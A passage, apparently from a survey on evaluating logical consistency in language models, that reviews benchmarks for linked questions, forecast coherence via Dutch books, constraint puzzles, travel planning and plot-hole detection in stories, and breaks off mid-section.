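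They tested how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones, using 16 models and six benchmarks. Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. These are some of the results:

| Questions | Repeated sampling | Cross-contextual consistency | Model's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems | 0.861 | 0.917 | 0.532 |
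| Short factual questions | 0.792 | 0.823 | 0.490 |
| Common sense | 0.643 | 0.722 | 0.542 |
| High-school statistics | 0.577 | 0.597 | 0.496 |

Changing the context helped on all six benchmarks, but by only two to eight points. On the short factual questions, it also gave scores much closer to the actual share of right answers than repeated sampling did. This is weaker evidence because the models got most of these questions wrong, so any method that gave lower scores overall would have looked better.

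Neither form of sampling worked well on the statistics questions. Wu and colleagues found a cluster of these questions that models kept answering incorrectly regardless of context.

If two answers to the same question contradict each other, at least one is false, so disagreement is a useful warning. Agreement is weaker evidence that the answers are correct. Comparing answers to one question at a time can also miss conflicts between stable answers to different questions.

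### Asking linked questions

Testing joint consistency requires questions whose answers constrain one another. The three questions about the fire door and the alarm are a simple example. There are eight ways to answer them with yes or no, but only four are consistent, because the first two answers determine the third. A model that guesses at random would therefore pass half the time, so a tester should report this chance rate along with the score.

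The tester asks each question in a new conversation so that the model can't adjust later answers to fit earlier ones. Other conditions should stay the same. *Configuration Perturbation Induces Logical Contradictions Across Related Queries* tested four models and found that contradictions were about twice as common between answers from different configurations as between answers from the same one.

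High accuracy doesn't guarantee that linked answers agree. *BECEL*, an early benchmark (Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz, 2022), gives an example with ten questions that each compare two texts. Swapping the texts should not change the answer. Suppose a model gets the last two questions wrong in the original order and the first two wrong after the swap. Its accuracy is 80% both times, but four of its ten pairs of answers disagree.

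*Logical Consistency Under Pressure* introduces a larger benchmark, ConsistencyBench, with 1,904 questions grouped into 493 sets of linked questions. A set might test a chain of implications, or a rule and its contrapositive, such as "if the alarm was off, the guard was away" and "if the guard was not away, the alarm was not off". GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, had the best set-level score among 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. It scored 46.7% on the sets, although it answered 83.0% of the single questions correctly.

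Ordinary, independent errors would produce most of the gap between the two figures. The sets contain 3.86 questions on average. If each answer has an 83% chance of being right and errors are independent, a whole set has about a 49% chance of being right (0.83^3.86). The share of fully correct sets would be only 34% if every error fell in a different set, and about 83% if the errors were concentrated in as few sets as possible.

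The paper's abstract doesn't specify what makes a set pass. If every answer has to be correct, 46.7% is close to the 49% expected from independent errors, so the score adds little information beyond the accuracy. If the answers only have to be compatible, some sets with wrong answers may pass, so at most 46.7% of the sets are fully correct, which is again no better than independent errors would give.

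Other models had gaps of up to 57 points between accuracy and set-level score. Independent errors can't explain a gap that large, because with sets of this average size they produce a gap of at most about 46 points, at an accuracy of around 62%. A bias towards "yes" could produce a larger gap, and linked questions are good at exposing it. If every set asks whether the door was locked and whether it was unlocked, a model that always says yes gets half the questions right and fails every set.

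In *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, Johnson and Marasović suggest comparing a model's consistency with the range that equally accurate models could reach. The comparison would show whether a low set-level score reflects contradictory answers or just a lot of mistakes.

The same reasoning applies to the benchmark's repair method, Consistency-Guided Decoding. On average, it raised the set-level score by 6.6 points and accuracy by 2.8 points. For a model with an accuracy between 70% and 83%, a 2.8-point rise in accuracy would alone raise the share of fully correct sets by roughly four to seven points. The average gain in the set-level score may therefore come almost entirely from more accurate individual answers. The largest gain, 19.7 points for GPT-4o, is harder to explain this way.

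### Questions about combined facts

Models may contradict themselves because they lack the relevant facts, so it helps to supply them. In *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) took facts, such as that Thomas Mann won the Nobel Prize in Literature, from knowledge graphs, which store information as links between things. They gave the model the relevant part of the graph and asked it to judge whether a statement was correct.

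The tests combine facts with "not", "and" and "or". If a model accepts that Mann won the prize and that T. S. Eliot won it, it should accept that both won and reject the claim that Mann did not. The tester can check this without knowing who won, because the model's answers about single facts determine how it should answer about combinations.

Ghosh and colleagues found that models were often inconsistent, especially on complex statements, even when given the facts. Training on examples with correct answers made the models more consistent, but this result may not hold for harder questions. *LogiConBench* reports that leading models exceed 95% accuracy on earlier consistency benchmarks, but the best exact score on its own enumeration task was 34%.

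A model can also avoid contradictions here by refusing to commit itself, just as it can by answering "unknown" to every question about a case file. In *Coherence Under Commitment*, Mohammad and Hasan propose measuring this by adding the model's probability for a statement to its probability for the negation. A total near zero means the model has committed to neither. Reporting this total with the consistency score would show whether a model passed by giving compatible answers or by giving hardly any.

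### Forecasts that cannot all be right

Linked questions are especially useful for forecasts, because nobody can check a forecast for 2035 against the outcome yet. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for contradictions in tasks where a model's answers are hard to judge. They found that GPT-4's forecasts of sports records did not always move in one direction over time. The 100 metres world record can only fall or stay the same, so a model that forecasts a slower record for 2035 than for 2030 must be wrong about at least one of those years. They also found that a chess engine gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions.

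Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested forecasts of the next day's change in a share price. They measured the change in standard deviations, based on the previous 60 trading days. One especially incoherent set of forecasts contained these probabilities:

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| The price falls by no more than one standard deviation | 40.00% |
| The price stays level or rises by less than one standard deviation | 38.33% |
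| Either of these | 81.67% |

The first two events can't both happen, so the third probability should be the sum of the first two, 78.33%. Any two of the three forecasts are compatible, but all three together are not, so they form a minimal conflict among probabilities rather than yes-or-no claims.

A gambler could profit from the mistake by treating the probabilities as prices. She buys a ticket that pays $1 if the first event happens and another that pays $1 if the second does, for a total of $0.7833. She also sells a ticket that pays $1 if either event happens, for $0.8167, which leaves her with 3.34 cents. If one of the two events happens, she collects $1 and pays out $1. If neither does, nobody pays anything, so she keeps the 3.34 cents in every case.

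A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that forecasts for a finite set of events are coherent exactly when no Dutch book against them exists. Andrews and Sarkar therefore measure incoherence by the largest profit a gambler could guarantee:

profit = max<sub>b</sub> min<sub>j</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> *b*<sub>i</sub>(*M*<sub>ij</sub> − *p*<sub>i</sub>), with Σ<sub>i</sub> |*b*<sub>i</sub>| ≤ 1.

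Here *p*<sub>i</sub> is the forecast for event *i*, and *b*<sub>i</sub> is the stake on it, which is negative when the gambler sells. *M*<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if event *i* happens in outcome *j* and 0 otherwise. The gambler can stake at most $1 in total and chooses the stakes that give the best result in the worst outcome.

In the example, she holds three tickets of equal size, so her profit per dollar staked is a third of 3.34 cents, or about 1.11 cents. Raising the first two forecasts by the same number of percentage points, 1.11 each, and lowering the third by 1.11 makes the set coherent. Any other correction would change at least one forecast by at least that much.

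Andrews and Sarkar applied this to 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with 14 events for each of 100 combinations of share and date. Average profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

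Asking each question five times and averaging the answers did little to reduce incoherence, because GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five runs 95% of the time. Averaging coherent runs would have produced coherent forecasts, but each forecast came from a separate conversation, and the forecasts within a run already conflicted with each other.

Asking for all 14 forecasts in one prompt removed nearly all the incoherence. This result better represents a model writing a whole report at once, while separate questions better represent many users asking about related events. Questions that linked two shares made the forecasts less coherent, as did irrelevant remarks, such as the person asking saying they felt optimistic.

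### Consistency and accuracy in forecasts

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used ten fixed checks, each on a small group of related questions. They also measured inconsistency by the profit someone could guarantee by betting against the model's answers. A model fails a check on a group of questions if its answers are at least as inconsistent as giving 50% to one candidate and 60% to the other in a two-person race. OpenAI's o1-mini, a leading reasoning model at the time, failed often.

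The table shows seven of the checks, with *F* for the forecast. The first figure in each pair is for questions from forecasting websites, and the second is for questions based on news articles. The correlations are between inconsistency and forecasting error across models, so a high value means the more consistent models were also more accurate. The last column gives the result for a forecaster who answers 50% to every question.

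| Check | Rule | o1-mini's failures | Correlation with error | Always 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | *F*(P) + *F*(not P) = 1 | 58% / 52% | 0.60 / −0.36 | Passes |
| Paraphrase | Same forecast for both wordings | 56% / 53% | 0.57 / 0.13 | Passes |
| Consequence | *F*(P) ≤ *F*(Q) if P implies Q | 27% / 18% | 0.51 / 0.21 | Passes |
| And | *F*(P and Q) within the limits set by *F*(P) and *F*(Q) | 24% / 23% | 0.68 / 0.54 | Passes |
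| But | *F*(P or Q) = *F*(P) + *F*(Q and not P) | 60% / 63% | 0.20 / 0.63 | Fails |
| Conditional | *F*(P) × *F*(Q if P) = *F*(P and Q) | 41% / 66% | 0.92 / 0.71 | Fails |
| Double conditional | The same rule with three events | 30% / 54% | 0.78 / 0.75 | Fails |

Always answering 50% also passes the three checks not shown, so it passes seven of the ten. On the news questions, the three checks it fails correlate best with accuracy. The pattern is less clear on the website questions, where one of those three, "But", has a correlation of only 0.20. Still, a test of forecasts should include checks that a constant answer can't pass.

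Over all ten checks, inconsistency had a correlation with forecasting error of 0.62 on the website questions and 0.49 on the news questions. Errors on MMLU, a general exam unrelated to forecasting, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38. Consistency therefore predicted forecasting performance only slightly better than MMLU did, and Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that better models may do well at both consistency and forecasting. They also tested only a few models.

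Paleka and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini forecast linked questions, such as a question and its negation, and replaced its answers with the closest consistent ones, as measured by the gambler's profit. The new forecasts were more consistent on the same check, but they were not reliably more consistent on other checks or more accurate.

Averaging a model's forecasts across paraphrases isn't guaranteed to improve even its consistency on paraphrases. Suppose a model forecasts 50% for a question, 60% for a paraphrase of it, and 70% for a paraphrase of the paraphrase. Averaging each forecast with the next gives 55% for the question and 65% for the first paraphrase, which are still ten points apart.

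These checks can find errors long before the outcome is known. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 groups of questions about events up to 2028, and Andrews and Sarkar measured incoherence in forecasts up to ten years ahead. But a coherent forecast can still be absurd. Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150%. Anyone could expect to win money by betting against this forecaster, but no set of bets would guarantee a profit.

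### Training on consistency without correct answers

Consistency can also serve as a training signal when no one has the correct answers. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a model label its own training examples as true or false. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, searches for the labels with the highest score

*U* = α*P* − *I*,

where *I* counts contradictions between labels and α sets the balance between the two parts. *P* measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. If the labels follow a pattern that the model already knows, such as mathematical correctness, it can predict them easily and *P* is high.

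The search works as follows:

1. It starts with a few random labels, usually eight.
2. It picks an example and gives it the label that the model considers most likely in light of the other labels.
3. If two labels now contradict each other, it tries the consistent alternatives for that pair and keeps the one with the highest score.
4. It keeps the changes if the total score has risen. Early in the search, it sometimes also keeps changes that lower the score, so that it doesn't get stuck.

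It checks only for contradictions between pairs of labels, such as two different answers to the same maths problem both being labelled correct, or answer A being labelled better than answer B and B better than A.

Such rules do little to determine which labels are correct. Suppose the examples are a thousand pairs of statements of the form "A is better than B" and "B is better than A", with exactly one true statement in each pair. There are 2^1000 consistent ways to label them, including one in which every label is wrong. The method can find the right labels only because the model has already learned something about what "better" means, and *P* is higher for labels that fit what it has learned.

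An earlier method shows how far consistency gets by itself. Contrast-consistent search, from 2022, looks inside a model for a signal that behaves consistently when a statement is negated. Wen and colleagues compared its accuracy with that of models trained on labels from their own method and on reference labels:

| Task | Contrast-consistent search | Wen and colleagues' method | Reference labels |
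|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting common misconceptions | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Checking maths solutions | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Choosing the better chatbot reply | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

The reference labels are the benchmark's correct answers for the first two tasks and crowd workers' judgments for the third. The comparison slightly favours the earlier method, because its signal doesn't indicate which side means "true" and Wen and colleagues counted whichever choice scored better. The earlier method still did much worse, and on chatbot replies it barely beat guessing.

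Wen and colleagues also used their method in training a chatbot based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it scored as well as a version trained on Anthropic's usual human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on maths and coding.

Wen and colleagues then removed the consistency rules from the search. This made the results only moderately worse on the misconceptions task. The rules were essential on chatbot replies, because without them the search almost always gave every example the same label, which is easy to predict but useless. The researchers conclude that *P* accounts for most of the method's performance, while the rules mainly prevent such failures.

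The method also depends on the model already having the right concept. In one test, Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to judge which was better. The resulting labels were no more accurate than random guesses.

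## Testing with puzzles and plans whose constraints are stated

Puzzles and planning tasks test joint consistency without requiring anyone to extract claims from a text. In these tasks, which computer scientists call constraint-satisfaction problems, the model is given every condition and proposes an answer, such as a seating plan or an itinerary. A program then checks the answer against all the conditions at once, which is quick even when finding an answer is hard.

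The program has to check the whole plan because each part can look fine separately. Suppose a traveller has €900, and the model's plan spends €280 on flights, €420 on hotels and €250 on food. Each amount is within the budget, and so are any two of them together, but all three come to €950.

A plan can also fail on timing. Zheng, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *NATURAL PLAN*, give the example of a 14-day trip with 7 days in Reykjavik, 4 in London and 5 in Bucharest. The only direct flights are between Reykjavik and London and between London and Bucharest, and the traveller wants to meet a friend in Bucharest between day 10 and day 14. The stays add up to 16 days, so the trip fits only if each of the two travel days counts for both cities. London has to come in the middle, which leaves two routes:

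- Bucharest on days 1–5, London on days 5–8, Reykjavik on days 8–14.
- Reykjavik on days 1–7, London on days 7–10, Bucharest on days 10–14.

Both routes have the right number of days in each city and use only direct flights. But on the first route, the traveller leaves Bucharest five days too early to meet the friend.

### A logic grid

Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025), in *ZebraLogic*, tested models on 1,000 logic-grid puzzles. Each puzzle has a row of houses whose residents differ in name, drink, hobby and so on. In one small example, Arnold, Eric and Peter live in houses 1 to 3, numbered from left to right. One drinks milk, one water and one tea, and their hobbies are cooking, photography and gardening. The clues are:

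1. Arnold is not in house 1.
2. Eric drinks milk.
3. The photographer is not in house 1.
4. The cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker.
5. Arnold drinks water.
6. The milk drinker is not in house 2.

The milk drinker has a neighbour on the left (clue 4), so can't be in house 1. Clue 6 rules out house 2, so Eric, who drinks milk, is in house 3 and the cook is in house 2. Arnold must then be in house 2 and Peter, the tea drinker, in house 1. The photographer can't be in house 1 or house 2, so Eric is the photographer and Peter is the gardener.

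If a model swaps those last two hobbies, seven of the nine cells are still right and the answer satisfies five of the six clues, but the model has not solved the puzzle. GPT-4o filled in 50.3% of the cells correctly and solved 31.7% of the puzzles.

The share of correct cells can also be lower than the share of puzzles solved. The best model at launch, OpenAI's o1, solved 81.0% of the puzzles but got 78.7% of the cells right. This can happen because large puzzles have more cells and models fail on them more often.

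### Constraints met and plans that meet them all

Travel plans show the same difference on a larger scale. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *TravelPlanner*, collected 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days. Each request states a few conditions, such as a budget or a type of room. The plan must also meet eight commonsense conditions that the request leaves out, such as not visiting the same restaurant twice. For each kind of condition, the benchmark reports two scores:

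share of constraints met = (constraints met, over all plans) / (constraints that apply, over all plans)

share of plans that meet all = (plans that meet every constraint) / (number of plans)

These are the scores for GPT-4-Turbo, the best model at launch, when the prompt included all the information it needed:

| Conditions | Share of constraints met | Share of plans that meet all |
|---|---|---|
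| Commonsense | 80.6% | 15.2% |
| Stated in the request | 44.3% | 23.1% |
| Both kinds | – | 4.4% |

If each plan had an independent 80.6% chance of meeting each of the eight commonsense conditions, about 18% of plans (0.806^8) would meet all eight. Some conditions were much harder than others, though. Nearly every plan had a sensible route between cities, but only about a third respected the hotels' minimum stays, so at most about a third could meet all eight conditions. Multiplying the separate pass rates gives about 12%, the share expected to meet all eight if failures were independent. The observed share was slightly higher, at 15.2%, which means that failures tended to occur in the same plans.

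The model met a smaller share of the stated conditions, yet more plans met all of them. This is because each request states only a few conditions, and the easiest requests state only a budget.

Xie and colleagues also tested a simple search program that tried to minimise cost. It met 72.0% of the commonsense constraints, but none of its 1,000 test plans met all eight. A program can therefore meet most of the constraints without producing any usable plans.

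Newer models still have this gap on harder tasks. On *TREK* (2026), another travel benchmark, GPT-5.6 avoided invented facts in 94.9% of 533 solvable tasks, gave a physically possible plan in 86.3%, and met all the traveller's needs in 50.7%. It met every requirement in 46.2% of tasks, compared with a median of 6.6% for the agents tested.

### How difficulty is controlled

One way to make a puzzle harder is to enlarge the search space, the number of possible answers. With *N* houses and *M* attributes, a logic grid can be filled in

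(*N*!)<sup>*M*</sup>

ways, because each attribute has *N*! possible orders. The example above has 6³ = 216 possible grids, while a puzzle with six houses and six attributes has about 1.4 × 10^17. The shape matters as well as the number of cells. Three houses with four attributes allow 1,296 grids, but four houses with three attributes allow 13,824. o1 solved 97.2% of the puzzles with fewer than 1,000 possible grids and 42.5% of those with at least 10 billion.

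A large puzzle can still be easy if its clues lead straight to the answer, so Lin, Le Bras and colleagues also count how often the solver Z3 runs into a contradiction and has to backtrack. A count of zero usually means simple deduction is enough to solve the puzzle.

Each trip in NATURAL PLAN has three to ten cities. Three cities can be visited in six orders and ten cities in 3,628,800, though flights and dates rule out most of them. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best of five models tested in 2024, solved 34.8% of the trips overall, and every model solved fewer than 5% of the ten-city trips.

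### Puzzles that may have no solution

Every ZebraLogic puzzle has a solution, so a model never has to recognise that the conditions contradict each other. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SATBench*, include impossible puzzles. They generated 2,100 logical formulas at random and had GPT-4o turn each into a story with conditions. One of their formulas, told as a story about musicians, gives these four:

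- Carol performs rock.
- Either Carol does not perform rock, or Bob performs jazz.
- Either Bob does not perform jazz, or Alice performs jazz.
- Alice does not perform jazz.

The first three imply that Alice performs jazz, which the fourth denies. Any three of the conditions are compatible, so the four form a minimal conflict. The hardest puzzles have 31 to 50 conditions, and the model has to say whether all of them can hold. These are some of the scores on those puzzles, without tools:

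| Model | Correct when a solution exists | Correct when none exists |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 91.1% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.4% | 83.6% |
| GPT-4o | 81.1% | 18.9% |

GPT-4o called most puzzles solvable whether they were or not, and its scores on solvable and unsolvable puzzles average exactly 50%, the same as guessing. DeepSeek-R1 made the opposite error, calling solvable puzzles unsolvable, so a tester should report both scores.

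A model can correctly judge a puzzle solvable without finding a solution. In one reasoning test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly judged 83.0% of the solvable puzzles to be solvable, but a judge model found a valid solution in 46.1% of its answers. The judge sometimes failed to extract a complete solution, so the true figure may be higher. Requiring the solution in a fixed format would let a program check it exactly.

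o4-mini had the best overall score at launch, 89.4%. It was right about 97.6% of the puzzles with fewer than 20 conditions and 78.0% of the hardest ones.

*Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) used impossible formulas of a kind that is usually solvable, so that a model couldn't succeed by assuming the typical answer. Here too, models detected a smaller share of the impossible cases as the formulas grew, and this was true even of reasoning models such as GPT-5. Recognising an impossible trip seems to be easier. GPT-5.6 correctly refused 97.0% of the impossible requests in TREK. It also produced physically possible plans for 86.3% of the solvable tasks, so it did not simply refuse everything.

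### Relations in time and space

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Temporal Reasoning Benchmarking Framework for LRMs*, introduced TRACE, a program that generates questions about Allen's thirteen relations between events. A prompt states some relations, such as "A after C" and "B during C", and asks whether another relation holds. The program sets the difficulty with the formula

difficulty = *n*^1.75 × *w*,

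where *n* is the number of events and *w* is the average weight of the stated relations. "Equals" has a weight of 0.8, "before" 1, and "overlaps" and "during" 2. With an average weight of 1.46, three events give a difficulty of about 10 and sixteen give about 187.

Scores fell steadily as difficulty rose, which Zhou and colleagues take as support for the formula. But the average weight stayed between about 1.4 and 1.5 at all six levels. The result therefore shows that more events make the questions harder, and it barely tests the weights.

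Without tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best average score over the 1,200 questions, 83.0%. An answer counted only if its conclusion was right and every step of the reasoning was valid. At the hardest level, 97.5% of its answers had the right conclusion, but 22.0% also had at least one invalid step, so its score was 75.5%.

Both figures need some caution. For each pair of events, the program generates thirteen yes-or-no questions, one per relation, and the correct answer to twelve of them is no. If the sample kept that proportion, a model that always answered no would get 92% right. The check on reasoning rejects steps that are true but less specific than the premises allow, so some steps counted as invalid may only be incomplete.

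QSTRBench, from Cohn and Blackwell, covers nine systems for describing space and time. An answer that lists only some of the possible relations gets no credit. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 6% on the 1,806 questions, and GPT-5.2, released about two years later, scored 92%. The hardest system has 22 relations between regions, some of which describe how one region lies inside the hollows of another. Over three runs, GPT-5.2 answered 78% of those questions correctly on average, but it got only 67% right in all three.

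### Scores with and without a solver

A model can also translate the conditions into formulas and leave the search to a solver, which raises scores on logic grids. In *Logic.py* (2025), Llama 3.1 70B solved 24.9% of the ZebraLogic puzzles by itself and 91.4% with a solver.

*From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (2026) reports a score of 97.9% for a solver combined with Devstral Small 2, an open model with 24 billion parameters. The best score without a solver on the public leaderboard in June 2026 was 91.7%, from o3-mini. That model dates from January 2025, so current models would probably score higher without a solver. The paper also introduces a harder set of puzzles, ZebraExtreme, and its method solved 84.75% of them.

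The clues' regular wording makes them easy to translate, which contributes a lot to these scores. The scores measure the model and solver together, so a tester who wants to know whether the model itself keeps conditions consistent should run it without the solver.

A program that only checks answers would help too. GPT-4o solved 31.7% of the logic grids when it gave one answer per puzzle, and majority voting over 32 samples raised this to 38.0%. But at least one of the 32 samples was right for 60.3% of the puzzles. Because each puzzle has only one solution, a program that tested every clue could pick out the right answer from the samples without an answer key. Asking GPT-4o to look for its own mistakes raised the score only to 33.0%.

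*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) describes the NATURAL PLAN benchmark as saturated by GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash without help. On its own, the smaller GPT-5-mini solved 88% of the calendar tasks, 24% of the meeting tasks and 2% of the trip tasks. With agents that wrote the task in a formal planning language, it reached 93.3%, 53.3% and 8.0%.

Search tools can help a model, but having to use them can also make the task harder. When GPT-4-Turbo had to look up flights and hotels itself, the share of its TravelPlanner plans that met every condition fell from 4.4% to 0.6%. A tester should therefore report which tools a model had.

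### What a high score implies for free writing

A model that solves these puzzles can find an answer that meets many stated conditions together. When it writes a report, it creates the conditions itself and has to notice them. For example, if it writes that a guard arrived at 9:00 after driving for two hours, the guard can't have been at home at 8:00, even though this is not written anywhere.

Zeevi, Jensen and Strome moved constraints from a list into laboratory reports and found that noticing conditions in prose can be much harder for models than meeting listed ones. Their experiment tested how models read reports, and writing reports may be easier or harder.

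TravelPlanner comes close to measuring both abilities in the same models, because it scores stated and unstated conditions separately. GPT-4-Turbo met a larger share of the unstated conditions than of the stated ones. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of leaving a condition unstated, because the conditions also differ in difficulty. For example, one unstated condition is that a plan shouldn't repeat an attraction, and none of GPT-4-Turbo's plans did so when it had all the information.

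Writing down unstated conditions can make them easier to notice. *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) turns each TravelPlanner constraint into a separate condition that the agent must confirm before it continues. A model writing a report could keep a similar list of times, places and quantities, but it would have to add to the list after every sentence.

A model that scores low on puzzles may still write consistent reports. The program behind ZebraLogic starts with a finished grid and writes clues that are true of it, so the clues cannot conflict. A model can likewise choose the dates and places first and then describe them. The report would be consistent even if the model could not work out those dates and places from the description alone.

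A direct test would have the same models solve puzzles involving fifteen events and write accounts of about as many events, then check the solutions and the accounts for contradictions. None of the benchmarks in this section does that. The comparison would also have to allow for how many places and times each account gives.

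## Finding contradictions in long stories, reports and encyclopedias

The reader of a long story or report has to pick out the claims that must agree from thousands of words, whereas a puzzle lists them. Researchers either ask a model to detect whether a text contradicts itself, or have a model write a text and then count its contradictions. A detection test can have an answer key, because the tester can plant the contradictions. When a model writes the text, nobody knows how many contradictions there are, so the count depends on the checker.

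### How to plant a plot hole

Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, tested whether language models can detect contradictions in short stories, half of which contain a planted one. Their benchmark, FlawedFictions, covers continuity errors, in which a story contradicts something it has already established. A well-known example is Dr Watson's war wound, which is in his shoulder in one Sherlock Holmes story and his leg in another.

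If *F* is the set of all claims in the story, a claim φ is a continuity error when

*F* \ {φ} ⊨ ¬φ,

which means that everything else in the story implies that φ is false. Any number of claims can contribute to this, so the definition covers conflicts of every size. A fuller version adds the reader's background beliefs, which work like the premises about clocks and driving speed in the Keller example.

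Taken literally, the definition is too broad. In ordinary logic, contradictory claims imply every statement, so a story that contradicts itself about a wound also implies that Holmes did not live on Baker Street. The definition would count his address as an error. Requiring φ to belong to a minimal conflict would solve this.

Ahuja and colleagues planted the errors as follows:

1. A model divides a story into three acts and lists facts that the first act establishes.
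2. It rates how much each fact matters to the later acts, and the method keeps those of middling importance. Reversing a trivial fact might change nothing later, and reversing a central one could turn the story into nonsense.
3. A model rewrites the whole story with one fact reversed, along with whatever depends on it.
4. A program joins the original first act to the second and third acts of the rewritten story.
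5. A model sees the joined story with the changed lines marked and judges whether they create a contradiction. The story stays only if the model says yes in at least four of five runs.
6. At least three people check the contradiction, and a majority must accept it.

Suppose the first act of the original story says that a miller can't swim. In the rewritten story he can, and in the second act he escapes by swimming across a river. Both stories are consistent, but if the original first act is joined to the rewritten second act, a man who can't swim escapes by swimming.

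People accepted about 70% of some 300 edited stories. The benchmark contains 207 of these and 207 unaltered stories, and the stories average 731 words. A second set has 200 fairy tales that average 2,703 words, and 97 of the tales contain planted errors.

### How well models found the errors

Ahuja and colleagues scored models on two tasks. In the first, the model says whether a story contains an error. In the second, localisation, it must also pick out the sentences that contain the error and the sentences they contradict, getting at least one sentence right in each selection. For an unaltered story, answering "no error" is enough on both tasks, so a model that always gives this answer scores about 0.50 on each.

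For comparison, nine undergraduates studying English read 50 of the short stories, with three readers for each. These are some of the results from early 2025:

| Detector | Short stories, accuracy | Short stories, localisation | Longer stories, accuracy | Longer stories, localisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| The same, with a second model call to verify the error | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
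| o1, medium effort | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| Entailment classifier, every pair of sentences | 0.53 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Always "no error" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Human readers | 0.76 | 0.68 | – | – |

On the short stories, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the human readers, but most models did much worse. On the longer stories, most models were close to chance. Only o1 and the older GPT-4-turbo located errors better than a baseline that always gives the same answer, and they beat it by two points. The pairwise classifier almost never located an error, partly because two sentences can look contradictory out of context.

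More reasoning did not reliably help. When o3-mini's reasoning grew from under 1,000 to over 5,000 tokens per story, the accuracy of its verdicts on short stories rose from 0.55 to 0.63, but its localisation score, which measures whether it finds the right sentences, fell from 0.52 to 0.47. This difference is a good reason to score both. Ahuja and colleagues observed that reasoning models often settled on a wrong candidate and kept producing arguments for it.

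Many false alarms came from misreading the story. Models flagged bluffs, a villain's pretence of kindness, and magic in fairy tales as contradictions. They also lost track of how many characters were alive or how much time had passed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly flagged a story in which a character says they won't try any suit more than once and then tries several suits. Human readers rarely made such mistakes. They raised fewer false alarms than the best models but overlooked more of the planted errors.

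These scores are for models that are now old. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025), which uses FlawedFictions to train and test reasoning models, repeats figures of 53% for Qwen2.5-32B and 63% for o3-mini without adding results for newer leading models. Current models would probably do better, but how much better is unclear from the early scores.

### Errors in summaries and retellings

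Ahuja and colleagues also ran their best detector, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with verification, on stories written by models. The models summarised 200 fairy tales in about 1,000 words each and retold the 207 unaltered short stories in a modern setting. The detector flagged 31% of the original fairy tales and at least 45% of each model's summaries. It flagged 14% of the original short stories, 27% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's retellings and 53% of GPT-4o-mini's.

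In one fairy tale, a dragon is in a year-long sleep when his brothers wake him, and he then chases a prince. Claude 3.5 Haiku's summary left out the brothers, so the dragon went straight from his long sleep to the chase. Every remaining sentence is true of the original, so a checker that compared each one with the source would find nothing wrong. The summary is contradictory only if we assume that the dragon slept through the whole year, as most readers would, since nothing in the summary wakes him.

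Some retellings failed because they moved an event to a new setting without adapting it. For example, characters in a fairy tale may accept a talking horse without surprise, but someone in a modern city should react to it.

The detector's own error rate makes the percentages hard to interpret. If the original short stories contain no errors, the 14% of them that it flagged are all false alarms. Its accuracy of 74% then implies that it found about 62% of the planted errors. If it worked equally well on the retellings, the 27% for Claude 3.5 Haiku would be about right, because misses and false alarms would cancel out. The 53% for GPT-4o-mini would mean that about 81% of its retellings contain an error. These estimates are rough because a detector that flags magic as an error may raise more false alarms when magic appears in a modern city.

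### Counting contradictions in what models write

In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured contradictions on a larger scale. Their benchmark, ConStory-Bench, has 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Some prompts give only a minimal plot, while others require the model to continue an opening, expand an outline, or connect a given beginning and end.

The checker, which runs on o4-mini, scans each story for passages that might conflict, compares them in pairs, and records two quotations and a reason for each contradiction. It looks for 19 types of error:

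| Group | Types of error |
|---|---|
| Time and plot | Conflicting dates; conflicting durations; being in two places at once; effects without causes; causes that break the story's logic; abandoned plot elements |
| Characters | Faulty memories; knowledge a character couldn't have; fluctuating skills; forgotten abilities |
| World | Broken rules of the world; broken social norms; conflicting geography |
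| Details | Changes in appearance; confused names; conflicting quantities |
| Style | Shifts in perspective; shifts in tone; shifts in style |

Some of these faults are not contradictions. If a story introduces a mysterious letter and never mentions it again, all its claims can still be true. The total therefore measures more than joint consistency, and the scores for time, geography and details measure it more directly.

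Longer stories offer more chances for error, so Li and colleagues report a density:

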